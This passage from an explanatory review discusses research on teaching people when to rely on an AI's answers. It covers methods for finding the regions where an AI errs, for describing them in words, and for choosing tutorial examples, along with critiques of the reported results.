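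The assumption about how people use the AI can completely change the result. Suppose people would have got all 20 images on which they use the AI wrong, and the AI gets them all right. They already score 90 without the rule, so the rule gains nothing. The program avoids this assumption by adding up the gain case by case, but for most of the traffic images it had only the random forests' estimates to use.

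How much people already rely on the AI also determines which kind of region is worth teaching. The table compares the region above with one where the AI is right on only 40 of 100 images. In both regions, people working alone are right on 70 of 100.

| Region and rule | Gain if people use the AI 20% of the time | Gain if they use it 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| AI right on 90: "use the AI" | 16 | 4 |
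| AI right on 40: "ignore the AI" | 6 | 24 |

People who seldom use the AI would benefit more from learning where it is good.

Mozannar and colleagues also set limits on each region. Its size must fall within a set range, its gain must reach a minimum, and the same action must be best for a chosen share of its cases. In their offline tests, a region had to contain at least 1% of the cases and have a gain of at least 2. With thousands of images, two fewer mistakes is a very low threshold, and a region could meet it by chance.

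The agreement limit can reject a region with a positive gain because of how the paper counts ties. The paper defines "use the AI" as the best action on a case only if the AI is right and the person is wrong, so every tie counts as "ignore the AI", even when both are right. In the region with a gain of 16, if the AI's errors are unrelated to people's, the AI alone is right on 27 of the 100 images, and the other 73 count as "ignore the AI". The researchers required 80% agreement in one test, which would reject this region under either rule. If ties counted as agreeing with both rules, 93 of the images would agree with "use the AI".

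Finding the best centre, radius and weights is hard because a tiny change in the radius usually has no effect but occasionally moves a case across the region's border. Mozannar and colleagues therefore let membership vary smoothly between 0 and 1 during the search and replace the strict limits with penalties. To avoid settling on a mediocre region, the program makes short runs from 20 starting points and then a long run from the best one.

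The program adds regions one at a time. Once a region has enough gain, the program assumes that people follow that region's rule and calculates later gains from there. A near copy of that region then gains almost nothing, so the search moves on to other cases. It stops when it has the requested number of regions or has made twice that many attempts.

If a case falls into several regions, people follow the rule that most of those regions share, and if it falls outside every region, they follow their usual habits. A computer can apply this formula easily, but a person who has learned ten rules would have to notice every region an image belongs to and count how many rules favor each choice. The formula also doesn't cover ties.

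### Offline tests of IntegrAI-Discover

Mozannar and colleagues first tested the regions without giving anyone lessons. They calculated how often a team would be wrong if the person followed every rule exactly, with ten regions from each method. For K-means and Domino, they worked out the better rule for each group afterwards. The figures are error rates on test cases, averaged over five random splits of the data, with standard errors:

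| Task | IntegrAI-Discover | Domino | K-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights in road images | 17.8% ± 0.2 | 18.9% ± 0.4 | 19.0% ± 0.5 |
| MMLU exam questions | 45.3% ± 0.3 | 48.1% ± 0.2 | 45.3% ± 0.3 |
| DynaSent (positive or negative sentences) | 20.2% ± 0.3 | 20.0% ± 0.2 | 20.0% ± 0.2 |
| MS-COCO (people in photographs) | 22.6% ± 0.4 | 22.7% ± 0.4 | 23.2% ± 0.1 |

IntegrAI-Discover beat the other methods on the road images by about 11 images in every 1,000. It tied with K-means on the exam questions and had no advantage on DynaSent. On MS-COCO, it matched Domino and did slightly better than K-means. Its added complexity sometimes helps a little, but a designer could start with K-means and lose very little on these tasks.

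The benefit is also modest compared with having no regions. The simulated person in the road test was right on 80% of images, so deciding every image alone would give an error rate of about 20%. Ten regions, followed perfectly, reduced that by roughly two percentage points.

In three of the four tests, the researchers simulated a person who was equally likely to be wrong on every case. Real people do worse on some kinds of cases than others, which the search could have used. DynaSent was the only test with real human answers, and the method had no advantage there. Prior reliance on the AI was also random, with a 50% chance of using it on each case. These tests therefore can't show whether accounting for people's real habits, the main difference from earlier methods, leads to better regions.

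Team error can be low even if the program hasn't found groups a person would recognise. To test whether methods find such groups, Mozannar and colleagues simulated an AI and a person who were each unusually good or bad on certain labelled groups, such as images taken at night. Accuracy was 95% in the good groups, 60% in the bad ones and 75% elsewhere. They then used the adjusted Rand index to compare each method's regions with these planted groups.

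The index measures how often two groupings agree on whether to keep a pair of cases together or apart, corrected for the agreement expected by chance. Identical groupings score 1 and random ones score about 0. For example, suppose the true groups are {A, B} and {C, D}, and a program returns {A, B, C} and {D}. The index is 0 because the two groupings agree on three of the six pairs, the same number that chance would produce on average.

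| Planted groups in | IntegrAI-Discover | Domino | K-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road images | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| MMLU | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| MS-COCO | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

All the methods did badly. On the road images, IntegrAI-Discover was barely better than chance and scored below both Domino and K-means. It scored highest on all three collections by another measure, the Fowlkes–Mallows index, but that index doesn't correct for chance.

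The test is somewhat harsh, because a program loses points for splitting one planted group into several useful pieces, and some planted groups overlapped. Still, scores this low suggest that the regions often do not match the categories people would use. This is a serious problem for tutorials, because learners have to recognise a region without the software's help. Stringham and colleagues also conclude that the success of this kind of teaching depends on better automatic discovery of these regions.

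### What people conclude from the groups

Someone has to look at a group of cases and work out what they have in common. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people do this correctly. Fifteen computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning each saw 12 groups of photographs in which the AI had tried to detect an object, such as a giraffe or a pair of skis. For each group, the student saw 20 images with the AI's failures marked and described in words where the AI did badly.

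The groups came from Domino, from a similar program called PlaneSpot, or from a random selection of the AI's errors. PlaneSpot ranks groups by their error rate multiplied by their number of errors, which favours large groups with high error rates. The students didn't know which method had produced each group.

Johnson and colleagues then collected other photographs that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the AI's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than on a comparison sample of photographs of the same object. They had enough matching photographs to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

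| Source of the images | Correct descriptions | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 6.8 points |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 7.9 points |
| Random errors | 35% | 6.7 points |

Domino was clearly better than random errors, but the study was too small to show whether PlaneSpot differed from either. Even with Domino, about one description in four was wrong. A designer who put these descriptions into a tutorial without checking them would teach some people to distrust the AI where it works well.

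A clear theme didn't make a description more reliable. The students marked which of the 20 images fitted their description, and the number that fitted had almost no correlation with whether the description was correct. When at least 15 images fitted, 60% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61% across all the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot.

Because the software selects errors, even a coherent group can mislead the designer. Suppose a collection has 500 photographs of trains in snow and the AI gets 20 of them wrong. If the software puts those 20 in one group, the designer sees only failures and concludes that the AI can't handle snow, although it is right on 96% of the photographs.

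People also disagreed about what they saw. Three students looked at each group, and all three gave the same description for only 25% of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot. For example, they agreed that the AI failed on broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the groups, all three gave different descriptions. These were students looking at everyday photographs, and doctors or other experts might do better with images from their own field. A designer working alone can't know whether a colleague would describe a group differently, so it seems sensible to ask several people and test each answer.

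People can also guide the search. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) begins with a single error. GPT-5 wrongly answered that Montreal is further north than London, perhaps because it associates cold places with the north. The software could then suggest a similar case, such as whether moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris means going north or south, which GPT-5 also got wrong. A person confirms whether the new case shows the same mistake, and the software uses each answer to choose the next case to show them.

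Zhang and colleagues tested this with online comments from a collection used to train software that detects abuse. For one group of comments, the best version correctly judged whether a comment belonged to the group 85.8% of the time after asking about 250 of 12,504 comments, or 2%. Groups of comments that mentioned women or Christians needed only a few hundred answers. For some groups based on readers' reactions, such as "sad", classification barely improved with fewer than 1,000 answers.

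However, the researchers already had labels for all of these groups. The experiment shows that software can easily learn a group once a person can recognise its members, but not how the person would notice the group in the first place. It also measured only group membership, not whether a model made more errors within the groups.

The designer can test a description from any method by collecting new cases that fit it, whether or not the AI got them right, and measuring the AI's accuracy on them. The way she collects the cases can affect the accuracy she measures. Johnson and colleagues tried two ways of searching for photographs that fitted five descriptions, including water skis and giraffes with zebras. The AI was right on 65% of the photographs from one search and 35% from the other. When the researchers removed by hand the photographs that didn't fit the descriptions, the gap shrank but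 remained.

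## Describing the regions in words people can apply

Software can decide whether a case belongs to a region by calculating its distance from the region's centre. A person at work can't do this, so she can rely only on her memory of the region description, a sentence in the tutorial about which cases belong to the region.

The description must fit the cases inside the region and exclude those outside it. The AI in the earlier highway example was wrong on 60 of 100 images of highways at night and on 15 of 300 by day. Suppose ten of the night images show snow, and the AI is wrong on six of those. (These numbers are invented too.)

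| Description | Images it fits | AI's error rate on them | Share of night errors included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 400 | 19% | 100% |
| Highways at night | 100 | 60% | 100% |
| Highways at night in snow | 10 | 60% | 10% |

People who learn that the AI makes mistakes on "highways" will reject many of its correct answers. With a narrower description, such as "highways at night in snow", they will miss nine in ten of the errors they could have avoided.

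As with the traffic-light card, a description is also useless if she has to know the right answer to tell whether it applies.

Learners often make mistakes when they describe the regions themselves. In an earlier experiment by Mozannar and colleagues, which used an invented AI with known weaknesses, only half of the participants described the regions accurately. Those participants then did significantly better than the rest. This result led the researchers to generate the descriptions automatically.

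### Actionable, simple and significant

Cabrera and colleagues propose three principles for describing an AI's behaviour. One is that a description should be actionable, meaning it helps people decide whether to override the AI and what to answer instead. One of their examples is "our system often describes mountain climbing as skiing". A user who has read this and then sees the caption "skiing" knows to consider mountain climbing as another answer.

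People may not know what to do with an accuracy figure alone. In one experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake with help from a simulated AI. The AI was right on 40% of reviews under 50 words and 20% of reviews with more than three exclamation marks. Participants saw a warning about the AI's accuracy beside each of these reviews, but it didn't make them more accurate. The researchers think participants probably didn't know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was likely to be wrong. Since there were only two possible answers, choosing the opposite of the AI's answer would have been right 60% and 80% of the time, respectively. Telling participants to do that might have worked better than giving them an accuracy figure.

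The software in that experiment also decided which reviews got a warning, so the phrase "this type of instance" was clear enough. In a tutorial, the description has to name the type because learners will have to look for it without the software's help.

Descriptions should also be simple, so that people can understand and remember them. Cabrera and colleagues base this recommendation partly on the Marvin game, in which players did better when the error boundaries were simple. They also cite a study in which people who saw more details of a model became worse at detecting its errors, apparently because of information overload.

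Finally, descriptions should be significant, meaning they cover only behaviour that is common or has serious consequences. People start to ignore warnings they see constantly, and extra information takes attention away from the task. A rare error could still deserve a lesson if it might kill a patient.

Simplicity can conflict with accuracy. "Empty highways at night" may fit a region better than "highways at night", but it gives the learner one more condition to check. Cabrera and colleagues drew these principles from earlier research and call them an initial set. They didn't compare simple descriptions with complicated ones, so their experiments don't show how much accuracy to give up for a shorter description.

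### IntegrAI-Describe

Mozannar and colleagues' program for writing descriptions, IntegrAI-Describe, needs a short text about each case. For photographs, this can come from captioning software or from existing labels such as the weather and time of day. The program then works as follows:

1. It picks 15 random cases inside the region and 5 outside it.
2. A language model reads the 20 texts and writes a description that distinguishes the inside cases from the outside ones.
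3. The program turns the description into an embedding. It finds the outside case most similar to the description and the inside case least similar to it.
4. It adds both cases to the examples and asks the language model for a new description.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 for a set number of rounds.

The outside case can show that the description is too broad, and the inside case can show that it is too narrow or emphasises the wrong thing.

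Mozannar and colleagues illustrate this with a region of night-time highways without cars. The captions mention cars only when there are some, so the first description, "The highway during the night with clear, rainy or snowy weather", leaves out the empty road. The search then finds an image outside the region, showing a city street at night with many cars, and one inside it, showing a highway on a clear night. After two rewrites, the description is "driving on a clear and uncongested highway during the night in various weather conditions".

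The city street in this example isn't a highway, so the first description already excluded it. The program chose it because its caption resembled the description, without checking whether the description fit. It still helped because the caption happened to mention cars. The AI may also get an outside case wrong, because "outside" only means outside this particular region.

The program doesn't check its final description either. After ten rounds the language model has seen 40 texts, while a region can contain thousands of cases.

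Mozannar and colleagues tested the program on sets of photographs that all contained the same object, such as an apple. It had to describe each set in one word, and they measured how close that word was in meaning to the object's name:

| Method | Similarity to the name (maximum 100) |
|---|---|
| Most representative existing caption | 39.8 ± 1.9 |
| SEAL, an earlier program | 44.1 ± 2.5 |
| IntegrAI-Describe without outside examples | 65.1 ± 3.2 |
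| With outside examples, no rewrites | 67.0 ± 3.1 |
| With outside examples, 5 rounds | 66.0 ± 3.2 |
| With outside examples, 10 rounds | 68.0 ± 3.3 |

The program described the apple photographs as "fruit" without outside examples, and as "apple" with outside examples and five rounds of rewriting. On average, though, outside examples helped only a little, and further rounds added little more. The differences between the last four rows are smaller than the margins of error. On another measure, which counts shared words, five rounds lowered the score and ten raised it, so some of these changes are probably noise.

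This test was also easy, because each set had one clear theme and a one-word answer, whereas the regions in the traffic-light tutorial were mixtures that often had no obvious name.

### Four methods on known weaknesses

Stringham and colleagues tested descriptions on weaknesses closer to those a tutorial would teach. They knew from the labels which school mathematics standards and exam subjects each model was bad at, and checked whether four methods would find the same weaknesses.

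The simplest method, Direct, is to give GPT-4o all the questions that the AI got wrong and ask it what kinds of question are likely to cause errors. The instructions are to name specific features and avoid vague words such as "complex". But GPT-4o isn't given any questions that the AI got right, so it could answer "involves fractions" because many of the errors involve fractions, even if the AI gets most fraction questions right.

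D5, which Zhong and colleagues designed to compare any two collections of text, uses the AI's correct answers as well as its wrong ones. GPT-4o reads samples of both and suggests features that are more common among the wrong ones. It then judges whether each feature applies to individual questions from both groups. D5 keeps the features that best separate the groups.

Stringham and colleagues also ran IntegrAI, with its region search set to look only for the AI's errors and with GPT-4o writing the descriptions.

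The fourth method uses mapper graphs, a tool from topology, the branch of mathematics that studies shape. It divides the embeddings into overlapping ranges by the length of their vectors and clusters nearby cases within each range. Because the ranges overlap, a case can belong to two clusters, and the program links clusters that share cases. It then merges linked clusters that contain errors, as long as each merger raises this score:

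error score = error ratio × coverage

In the earlier example with 2,000 cases, the score is about 1.51 for type B, 0.25 for all cases together and 0.01 for type A. The score is therefore highest for groups that are both large and error-prone. GPT-4o describes the errors in the highest-scoring groups, using the same prompt as Direct.

### Scoring the descriptions

Another language model, o3-mini, rated how well each description matched a known weakness, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). Its instructions used arithmetic with fractions as an example of a weakness. "Solving problems with fractions" scores 3 because it doesn't mention the operations, and "Working with number operations" scores 2 because it doesn't mention fractions.

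Stringham and colleagues also read some of the rated descriptions themselves. They found that descriptions that scored 4 were generally detailed enough. Those that scored 3 often left out something important and could mislead a learner, and those that scored 2 were too inaccurate to teach.

They compared o3-mini's ratings of the Direct descriptions with a person's ratings, using weighted Cohen's kappa:

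weighted kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The version of kappa they emphasise measures disagreement as the squared difference between the two ratings, so a two-point difference counts four times as much as a one-point difference. Kappa was 0.838, so disagreement was about 16% of what chance would produce. This is good agreement, but they report it only for Direct.

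The table gives the average scores when the methods saw the questions without the AI's written reasoning. The number in brackets is how many known weaknesses there were to find:

| Model and questions | Direct | D5 | IntegrAI | Mapper graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, MathCAMPS (1) | 3.00 ± 0.00 | 2.67 ± 0.58 | 3.00 ± 0.00 | – |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, MathCAMPS (5) | 3.67 ± 0.12 | 2.40 ± 0.20 | 3.13 ± 0.12 | 3.00 ± 0.00 |
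| Claude 3 Sonnet, MathCAMPS (7) | 2.86 ± 0.00 | 3.29 ± 0.00 | 3.00 ± 0.14 | 3.62 ± 0.16 |
| Claude 3 Opus, MathCAMPS (4) | 3.92 ± 0.14 | 3.33 ± 0.14 | 3.00 ± 0.00 | 3.67 ± 0.14 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, MathCAMPS (7) | 3.66 ± 0.08 | 3.43 ± 0.00 | 3.05 ± 0.08 | 3.00 ± 0.14 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, MMLU mathematics (5) | 4.47 ± 0.12 | 2.93 ± 0.12 | 2.40 ± 0.20 | 4.53 ± 0.12 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, MMLU health (2) | 3.50 ± 0.00 | 2.83 ± 1.04 | 2.67 ± 0.29 | 1.67 ± 0.29 |

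Direct beat IntegrAI in five rows, tied in one and did slightly worse in one, which is surprisingly good for a method that uses no correct answers. But no method was reliable. Mapper graphs, for example, had the best score in the table on mathematics and the worst on health.

The ± figures come from three runs of o3-mini as the judge. They don't measure how much the scores would change if the methods generated new descriptions, which could be a lot with only one to seven weaknesses per row.

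Stringham and colleagues also gave the methods the AI's chain of thought, its written reasoning on each question. This raised Direct's score for Claude 3 Sonnet from 2.86 to 3.48 but lowered its score on MMLU health from 3.50 to 2.17. When the reasoning lowered the score, more of the descriptions were about how complex a problem was or how many steps it needed. IntegrAI's best score in any setting was 3.25, for Claude 3 Opus with the reasoning included.

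The high scores on MMLU mathematics call for some caution because all five mathematics subjects counted as weaknesses, so a method could do well just by listing the topics in the questions. Direct and mapper graphs, which describe only errors, scored about 4.5. D5 looks for differences between right and wrong answers, and IntegrAI looks for differences between the inside and outside of a region. Both may have been at a disadvantage when every subject was a weakness.

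It is also unclear how Stringham and colleagues averaged the scores. They call the measure recall, which would normally mean finding the best description for each known weakness. But the worked example in their appendix takes one description and keeps its highest rating against any known weakness. If they calculated the whole table that way, several descriptions of the same weakness could score well while other weaknesses went unmentioned.

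A match score also doesn't measure whether people could use a description. "Requires addition of fractions" scored 3 because it was too narrow, but any pupil could apply it. An IntegrAI description about "complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning" also scored 3, though it would hardly help anyone choose which questions to keep from the AI.

Matching the labels exactly may not be the best goal. The four known weaknesses of Claude 3 Opus all involved fractions, including word problems and two similar standards on adding and subtracting them. A single lesson about fractions would be easier to remember than four separate ones, but it would be too broad if Opus handled other fraction problems well.

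### Whether poor descriptions explain failed lessons

The exam tutorial by Mozannar and colleagues didn't improve team accuracy, and Stringham and colleagues suggest that inaccurate descriptions may have contributed. This is plausible because IntegrAI's descriptions mostly scored around 3, a level at which Stringham and colleagues consider a description's teaching value uncertain. The earlier experiment, in which participants who gave accurate descriptions did better, also supports this explanation, though those participants may have been more careful or better at the task.

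Stringham and colleagues scored new descriptions of mathematics and health questions, not the sentences that learners read in the exam tutorial. Most of the tutorial's regions were based on subject names, and such regions should be easier to describe than a mixture of questions.

When Stringham and colleagues taught people the original descriptions, the learners got better at predicting the AI's errors, even though they applied some descriptions to the wrong questions. Team accuracy may therefore have stayed the same for a reason other than the quality of the descriptions, such as people not knowing the answers themselves.

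None of these experiments compared teaching good descriptions with teaching poor ones. A direct test would randomly assign learners to accurate or vague descriptions of the same regions, with the same teaching examples and final questions. Until someone runs that test, poor descriptions remain one possible explanation among several.

### Methods from 2026

Newer programs use contrast more. Huang and colleagues' *ProbeLLM*, which searches for a model's failures, gives a language model a few typical failures from each group. It also provides failures from the edge of the group, each paired with the most similar question that the tested model answered correctly. The pairs show where the failures stop, which Direct can't do. They also avoid a problem with IntegrAI, where an outside case may itself be an error.

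But ProbeLLM groups questions partly by how the model failed. GPT-5.2 writes a note about what went wrong in each answer, and the program embeds this note together with the question. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026), a language model similarly summarises the weakness in the AI's reasoning behind each mistake, such as failing to recognise a certain fact, and the program sorts the summaries into at most 25 categories by default. Like the failure patterns of research agents mentioned earlier, these descriptions could help a user check an answer but not decide whether to ask the AI.

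*TIDE* (2026) includes a prompt that shows a language model both failed and successful answers and asks for the "high-level capabilities" that the AI struggles with. These capabilities are probably too broad for a tutorial, like the "complex problem solving" group mentioned earlier.

Repantis and colleagues reverse the order and start with properties they can already describe. Every confirmed pattern therefore comes with a description, but the method can't find anything that nobody thought to list. On the two public benchmarks where it confirmed none of the listed properties, another program, SliceLine, still found groups with high error rates. The method can also report false patterns. In simulations with no real patterns, it did so more often than a standard correction for multiple tests, depending on its settings.

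The strictest check on wording comes from Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeAgent*, which studies AI agents that carry out tasks in several steps, such as editing code or filling in spreadsheets. The program keeps a description c only if a language model judges that:

c(r) = 1 for every failure r in the group, and c(r) = 0 for each of the 15 most similar failures outside it

This is close to the requirement at the start of this section, except that the outside cases are other failures instead of successes. A description can therefore pass by separating two kinds of mistake, even if it doesn't separate the tasks where the agent fails from those where it succeeds.

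Two people then checked 30 failures, each paired once with its own description and once with a similar description from another group. On average they accepted 90.0% of the correct descriptions and rejected 83.3% of the similar ones. They could usually tell whether a description fitted, but they were judging failures that had already happened. One description is about an agent that plans a necessary step and never carries it out, which a user can't see when she assigns the task. Another is about tasks that call for a JSON file, a common data format, where agents keep researching and never create the file. She could recognise such a task in advance, but the description is based on only four failures, and she couldn't learn from it how often agents deliver JSON files successfully.

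There are also far too many descriptions to teach. Huang, Ma and colleagues collected 1,244 failures from 22 combinations of models and supporting software. The failures formed 565 groups, the largest of which had 15 failures. A designer would have to choose a few descriptions or merge similar ones, and merging could make them less exact.

ProbeAgent also tests whether an explanation of one failure holds for other tasks. It creates new tasks that keep the suspected cause but change details such as the topic or file format, and runs the same agent on them. Of the 119 explanations tested, 20 met the standard for recurring behaviour, which required at least three new tasks and the same error in at least two thirds of them. For another 48, the error didn't recur in any new task. For 26, it recurred less often than the standard required, and the remaining 25 had too few new tasks to judge. The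 standard was fairly generous, because an error counted for a task if it appeared in any one of several attempts. An explanation can therefore fit the original failure but poorly predict errors on other tasks.

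## Choosing examples and running the lessons

Advice such as "ignore the AI on highways at night" is easier to grasp with a few pictures. A designer therefore needs teaching examples, which are cases that represent each region in the tutorial, and must decide what learners will do with them.

### How people might generalise from an example

Which examples work best depends on what people learn from them. Mozannar and colleagues (2021) assume that a learner keeps her prior habits except when a new case resembles an example she remembers. In that case, she applies the example's lesson, which is either "use the AI" or "ignore the AI". They base this on cognitive science research suggesting that people make complex decisions by recalling similar experiences.

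In the model, each remembered example has a threshold. Its lesson applies to a new case if:

similarity between the new case and the example > the example's threshold

Nobody knows exactly which cases a learner finds similar, so the researchers use embeddings to approximate this similarity. They call the threshold a radius because it determines how broadly the lesson applies, although a higher threshold means a smaller region.

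If several lessons apply and disagree, they vote, and closer examples count for more:

support for using the AI = similarities to the "use the AI" examples that apply ÷ similarities to all the examples that apply

The learner uses the AI if this comes to more than half.

Suppose she remembers two examples. One is a highway at night, with the lesson "ignore the AI" and a threshold of 0.6. The other is a city street by day, with the lesson "use the AI" and a threshold of 0.5. She then sees three new images (the numbers are invented):

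| New image | Similarity to the night highway | Similarity to the daytime street | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty highway at night | 0.80 | 0.20 | Ignores the AI |
| Busy road at dusk | 0.65 | 0.70 | Uses the AI |
| Snowy car park | 0.30 | 0.40 | Follows her usual habit |

Neither lesson applies to the car park, but both apply to the road at dusk, where support for using the AI is 0.70 ÷ 1.35, or about 52%.

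The learner sets the thresholds in her head, so the designer can't see them. If she set the first threshold at 0.25 instead of 0.6, she would ignore the AI in the snowy car park too, which would be like applying the earlier warning about type B cases to type A as well. Much of the 2021 lesson is meant to help people set this threshold correctly.

The model also assumes that the learner's own skill at the task stays the same. This is reasonable for experts, whom Mozannar and colleagues had in mind, but a beginner who sees the right answer after every example may also get better at the task.

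### GREEDY-SELECT

With a model of the learner, software can choose examples by simulating their effect. The program from the 2021 paper, GREEDY-SELECT, first works out the better choice for every case in the data. This is "use the AI" if the AI's expected loss is no higher than the person's, so ties go to the AI. (In the 2023 paper, ties go to the person.)

The program starts with a simulated learner who has seen no examples. It tries each case as an example, with every threshold that would change which cases the lesson covers, and calculates the team's errors if the learner also learned that lesson. It keeps the example and threshold that reduce the errors most, then repeats the search for the next lesson.

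The designer also chooses how consistent each region must be. At 100% (CONSISTENT-RADIUS), following the lesson must be the better choice for every case in its region. At 0% (DOUBLE-GREEDY), the program can accept any number of exceptions if a larger region prevents more errors overall.

Taking the best lesson at each step doesn't always give the best set. Suppose lesson A would prevent 30 errors and lessons B and C would prevent 25 each. B and C have no errors in common, but A would also prevent 15 of B's errors and 15 of C's. If there is room for two lessons, the program takes A first and then B, which adds only 10, for a total of 40. B and C together would have prevented 50.

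Mozannar and colleagues prove a limit on how much the program can lose in this way:

L(D_m) ≤ (1 − 1/e) × L(D*) + (1/e) × L(∅)

Here L(D_m) is the team's loss after the m lessons the program chose, L(D*) is the loss after the best possible m lessons, and L(∅) is the loss with no lessons. Since 1/e is about 0.37, the program's lessons achieve at least 63% of the improvement that the best lessons could. For example, if untrained people were wrong on 30% of cases and the best nine lessons would reduce that error rate to 10%, the program's nine lessons would reduce it to 17.4% or less.

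The proof requires the 100% setting and a learner who applies each lesson to exactly the right region. Then a new lesson can never cause errors, and overlapping lessons never conflict. Adding a lesson late in the tutorial therefore helps no more than adding it at the start would have, which limits how much an early choice can hurt later ones.

Regions in real data rarely satisfy this. In the type B example, if the designer judges each case by whether the AI got it right, "use the AI" is the better choice for 175 cases and "ignore the AI" for the other 325, so no region that includes both kinds would qualify. The program would have to split type B into fragments that a person probably couldn't recognise, or the designer would have to lower the setting and give up the guarantee.

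The guarantee also covers only the data from which the program chose the examples, so the lessons could work less well on new cases. Mozannar and colleagues also consider the harder problem of finding the fewest lessons that bring errors on a separate set of cases down to a target. They show that it is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large version of it quickly.

### Simulations of the learner model

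The researchers first tested GREEDY-SELECT on simulated people. The cases were Wikipedia passages with questions about them, grouped by topic into 15 clusters. They gave the simulated AI and the simulated person different error rates on each cluster.

The table is for people who are more accurate than the AI but use it too much. It shows how far their accuracy was below that of the best possible rule, which always picks whichever of the two has the lower error rate on a cluster. The lessons used 30 examples from DOUBLE-GREEDY, and the results are averages over ten random settings:

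| Condition | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Designer has full information | 6.4 ± 1.6 |
| Designer doesn't know the person's prior reliance | 6.9 ± 1.8 |
| Learner misjudges how far each lesson reaches | 9.7 ± 3.0 |
| Designer doesn't know where the person makes errors | 13.5 ± 5.1 |
| All three problems together | 15.1 ± 4.0 |
| No lessons | 16.7 ± 1.2 |

The lessons closed about 10 points of the 16.7-point gap with full information, but only about 3 without knowledge of the person's own errors. This strongly supports collecting data on how people perform without the AI.

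A rough estimate of the person's errors may be good enough, though. In the condition without that knowledge, the researchers replaced the errors with random values, which is worse than any sensible guess. In a separate test, they gave the program error rates that were wrong by up to 25 percentage points on each cluster, and the learner's accuracy didn't noticeably drop.

Knowing the person's prior reliance made almost no difference, which is surprising because the 2023 paper's search for regions depends heavily on it. This may be because 30 examples cover most of the 15 clusters, so the simulated learner seldom relied on her habits. Habits could matter more in a tutorial with only seven or ten lessons.

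A second simulation used small photographs of ten kinds of object. The AI was right on about 90% of them, while the simulated person recognised six of the kinds perfectly and guessed on the rest. She was right on 91.0% with no lessons, and the best possible rule would have been right on 97.9%:

| How the examples were chosen | 4 examples | 8 examples | 14 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOUBLE-GREEDY | 96.3% | 96.4% | 96.5% |
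| K-medoids | 94.6% | 95.5% | 96.5% |

K-medoids is similar to K-means but picks a real case from the middle of each group, without taking errors into account. Careful selection helped when there were only four examples but made no difference when there were 14. Eight random examples gave 95.3%, almost the same as K-medoids.

The learners in both simulations are built to follow the researchers' model. They never forget a lesson, and they apply it to exactly the intended region except where the researchers added noise. The simulations therefore show how well the program works if the model is right, but they aren't evidence that people learn this way. Both simulations also used DOUBLE-GREEDY, the setting that the guarantee doesn't cover.

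In the experiment with real people, Mozannar and colleagues ran the program at the 100% setting and gave it no information about people's errors or habits. Judging by the table, this could have hurt the results. It probably mattered less here because they had built an AI that was always right on some topics and always wrong on others, so the better choice was fairly clear without that information.

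The 2023 paper instead uses IntegrAI-Discover to look for whole regions, and the tutorial then picks a random case from each region as the example. In the offline tests described earlier, DOUBLE-GREEDY's error rate was about 1 percentage point higher than IntegrAI-Discover's on road images, exam questions and photographs of people, and about the same on positive and negative sentences.

### Two versions of the lessons

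The way people work through the examples also changed between 2021 and 2023:

| Stage | 2021 lessons | 2023 lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Two practice questions | Practice questions and a human-AI card |
| Attempt | Answer, or let the AI answer without seeing what it would say | Answer, or use the AI's answer, which is on the screen |
| Feedback | The right answer and the AI's answer | Whether the learner and the AI were right |
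| The region | Two contrasting cases and ten typical words | A description, advice, the accuracy of the AI and of people, and a gallery of more cases |
| Last step | Write a rule in one's own words | Repeat every lesson that the learner got wrong |

Few other designs exist to compare them with. In late 2025, Stringham and colleagues wrote that the 2023 project was the only earlier work to include every stage from finding the AI's failures to testing the lessons on users.

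Of the two contrasting cases in the 2021 lessons, one lies just inside the region's border and the other just outside, and the better choice is different for each. In a lesson about plants, for instance, the learner might see a passage on a rare grass that belongs to the region and one on a national park that doesn't. The contrast should help her see where the lesson stops applying. However, two Wikipedia passages differ in many ways, and she has to work out which difference matters. The ten words, which software picked as the most influential in the region, were there to help with this.

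The 2023 lessons put this information into a description. They also begin with the human-AI card, which Mozannar and colleagues call the bare minimum people should know about an AI before working with it. The card draws partly on an earlier study of what pathologists wanted to know about an AI. Besides the inputs, training data and accuracy figures mentioned earlier, the card lists the AI's output, any data from an earlier round of general training, and what the AI was trained to do, such as detect objects or predict the next word.

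Some of this information can help users predict errors. The traffic-light card lists New York and the San Francisco Bay Area as the sources of the training images, so a user might reasonably be careful with photographs of a mountain village. The exam card describes the chatbot as "trained on all the internet", which is too vague to help with any particular question.

In the 2023 experiments, people who took no lessons also received the card, so the experiments test what the lessons add to a card that already includes overall accuracy and some figures for subgroups. Research cited in the 2021 paper by Mozannar and colleagues gives some reason to expect examples to add something. In that research, a stated accuracy figure affected people's trust in an AI, but the effect quickly shrank once they saw the AI at work.

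The example in each 2023 lesson is a random case for which the region's advice is the better choice. Ties count as "ignore the AI", so a case that both the AI and people get right can be the example in a lesson on ignoring the AI. A learner would then see the AI succeed and read that she should ignore it on cases like this. A designer can avoid the problem by limiting the examples in these lessons to cases that the AI got wrong.

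The gallery partly makes up for a poor example by showing many more cases from the region. The marketing lesson's gallery, for instance, included a question about which of four pricing methods is based on cost. A learner who browses the gallery can get a sense of the range of questions that "marketing" covers here.

The repetition at the end follows language-learning apps such as Duolingo. Learners see a lesson again if they answered its question incorrectly, but a correct answer doesn't show that they learned the rule. In the traffic-light task, someone who guesses "yes" or "no" will be right about half the time and skip those repeats. Someone who correctly ignores the AI but then misjudges the image herself has to repeat a lesson she already understood. A better test would show the learner a new case and ask whether she would use the AI on it.

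### A tutorial that teaches the task

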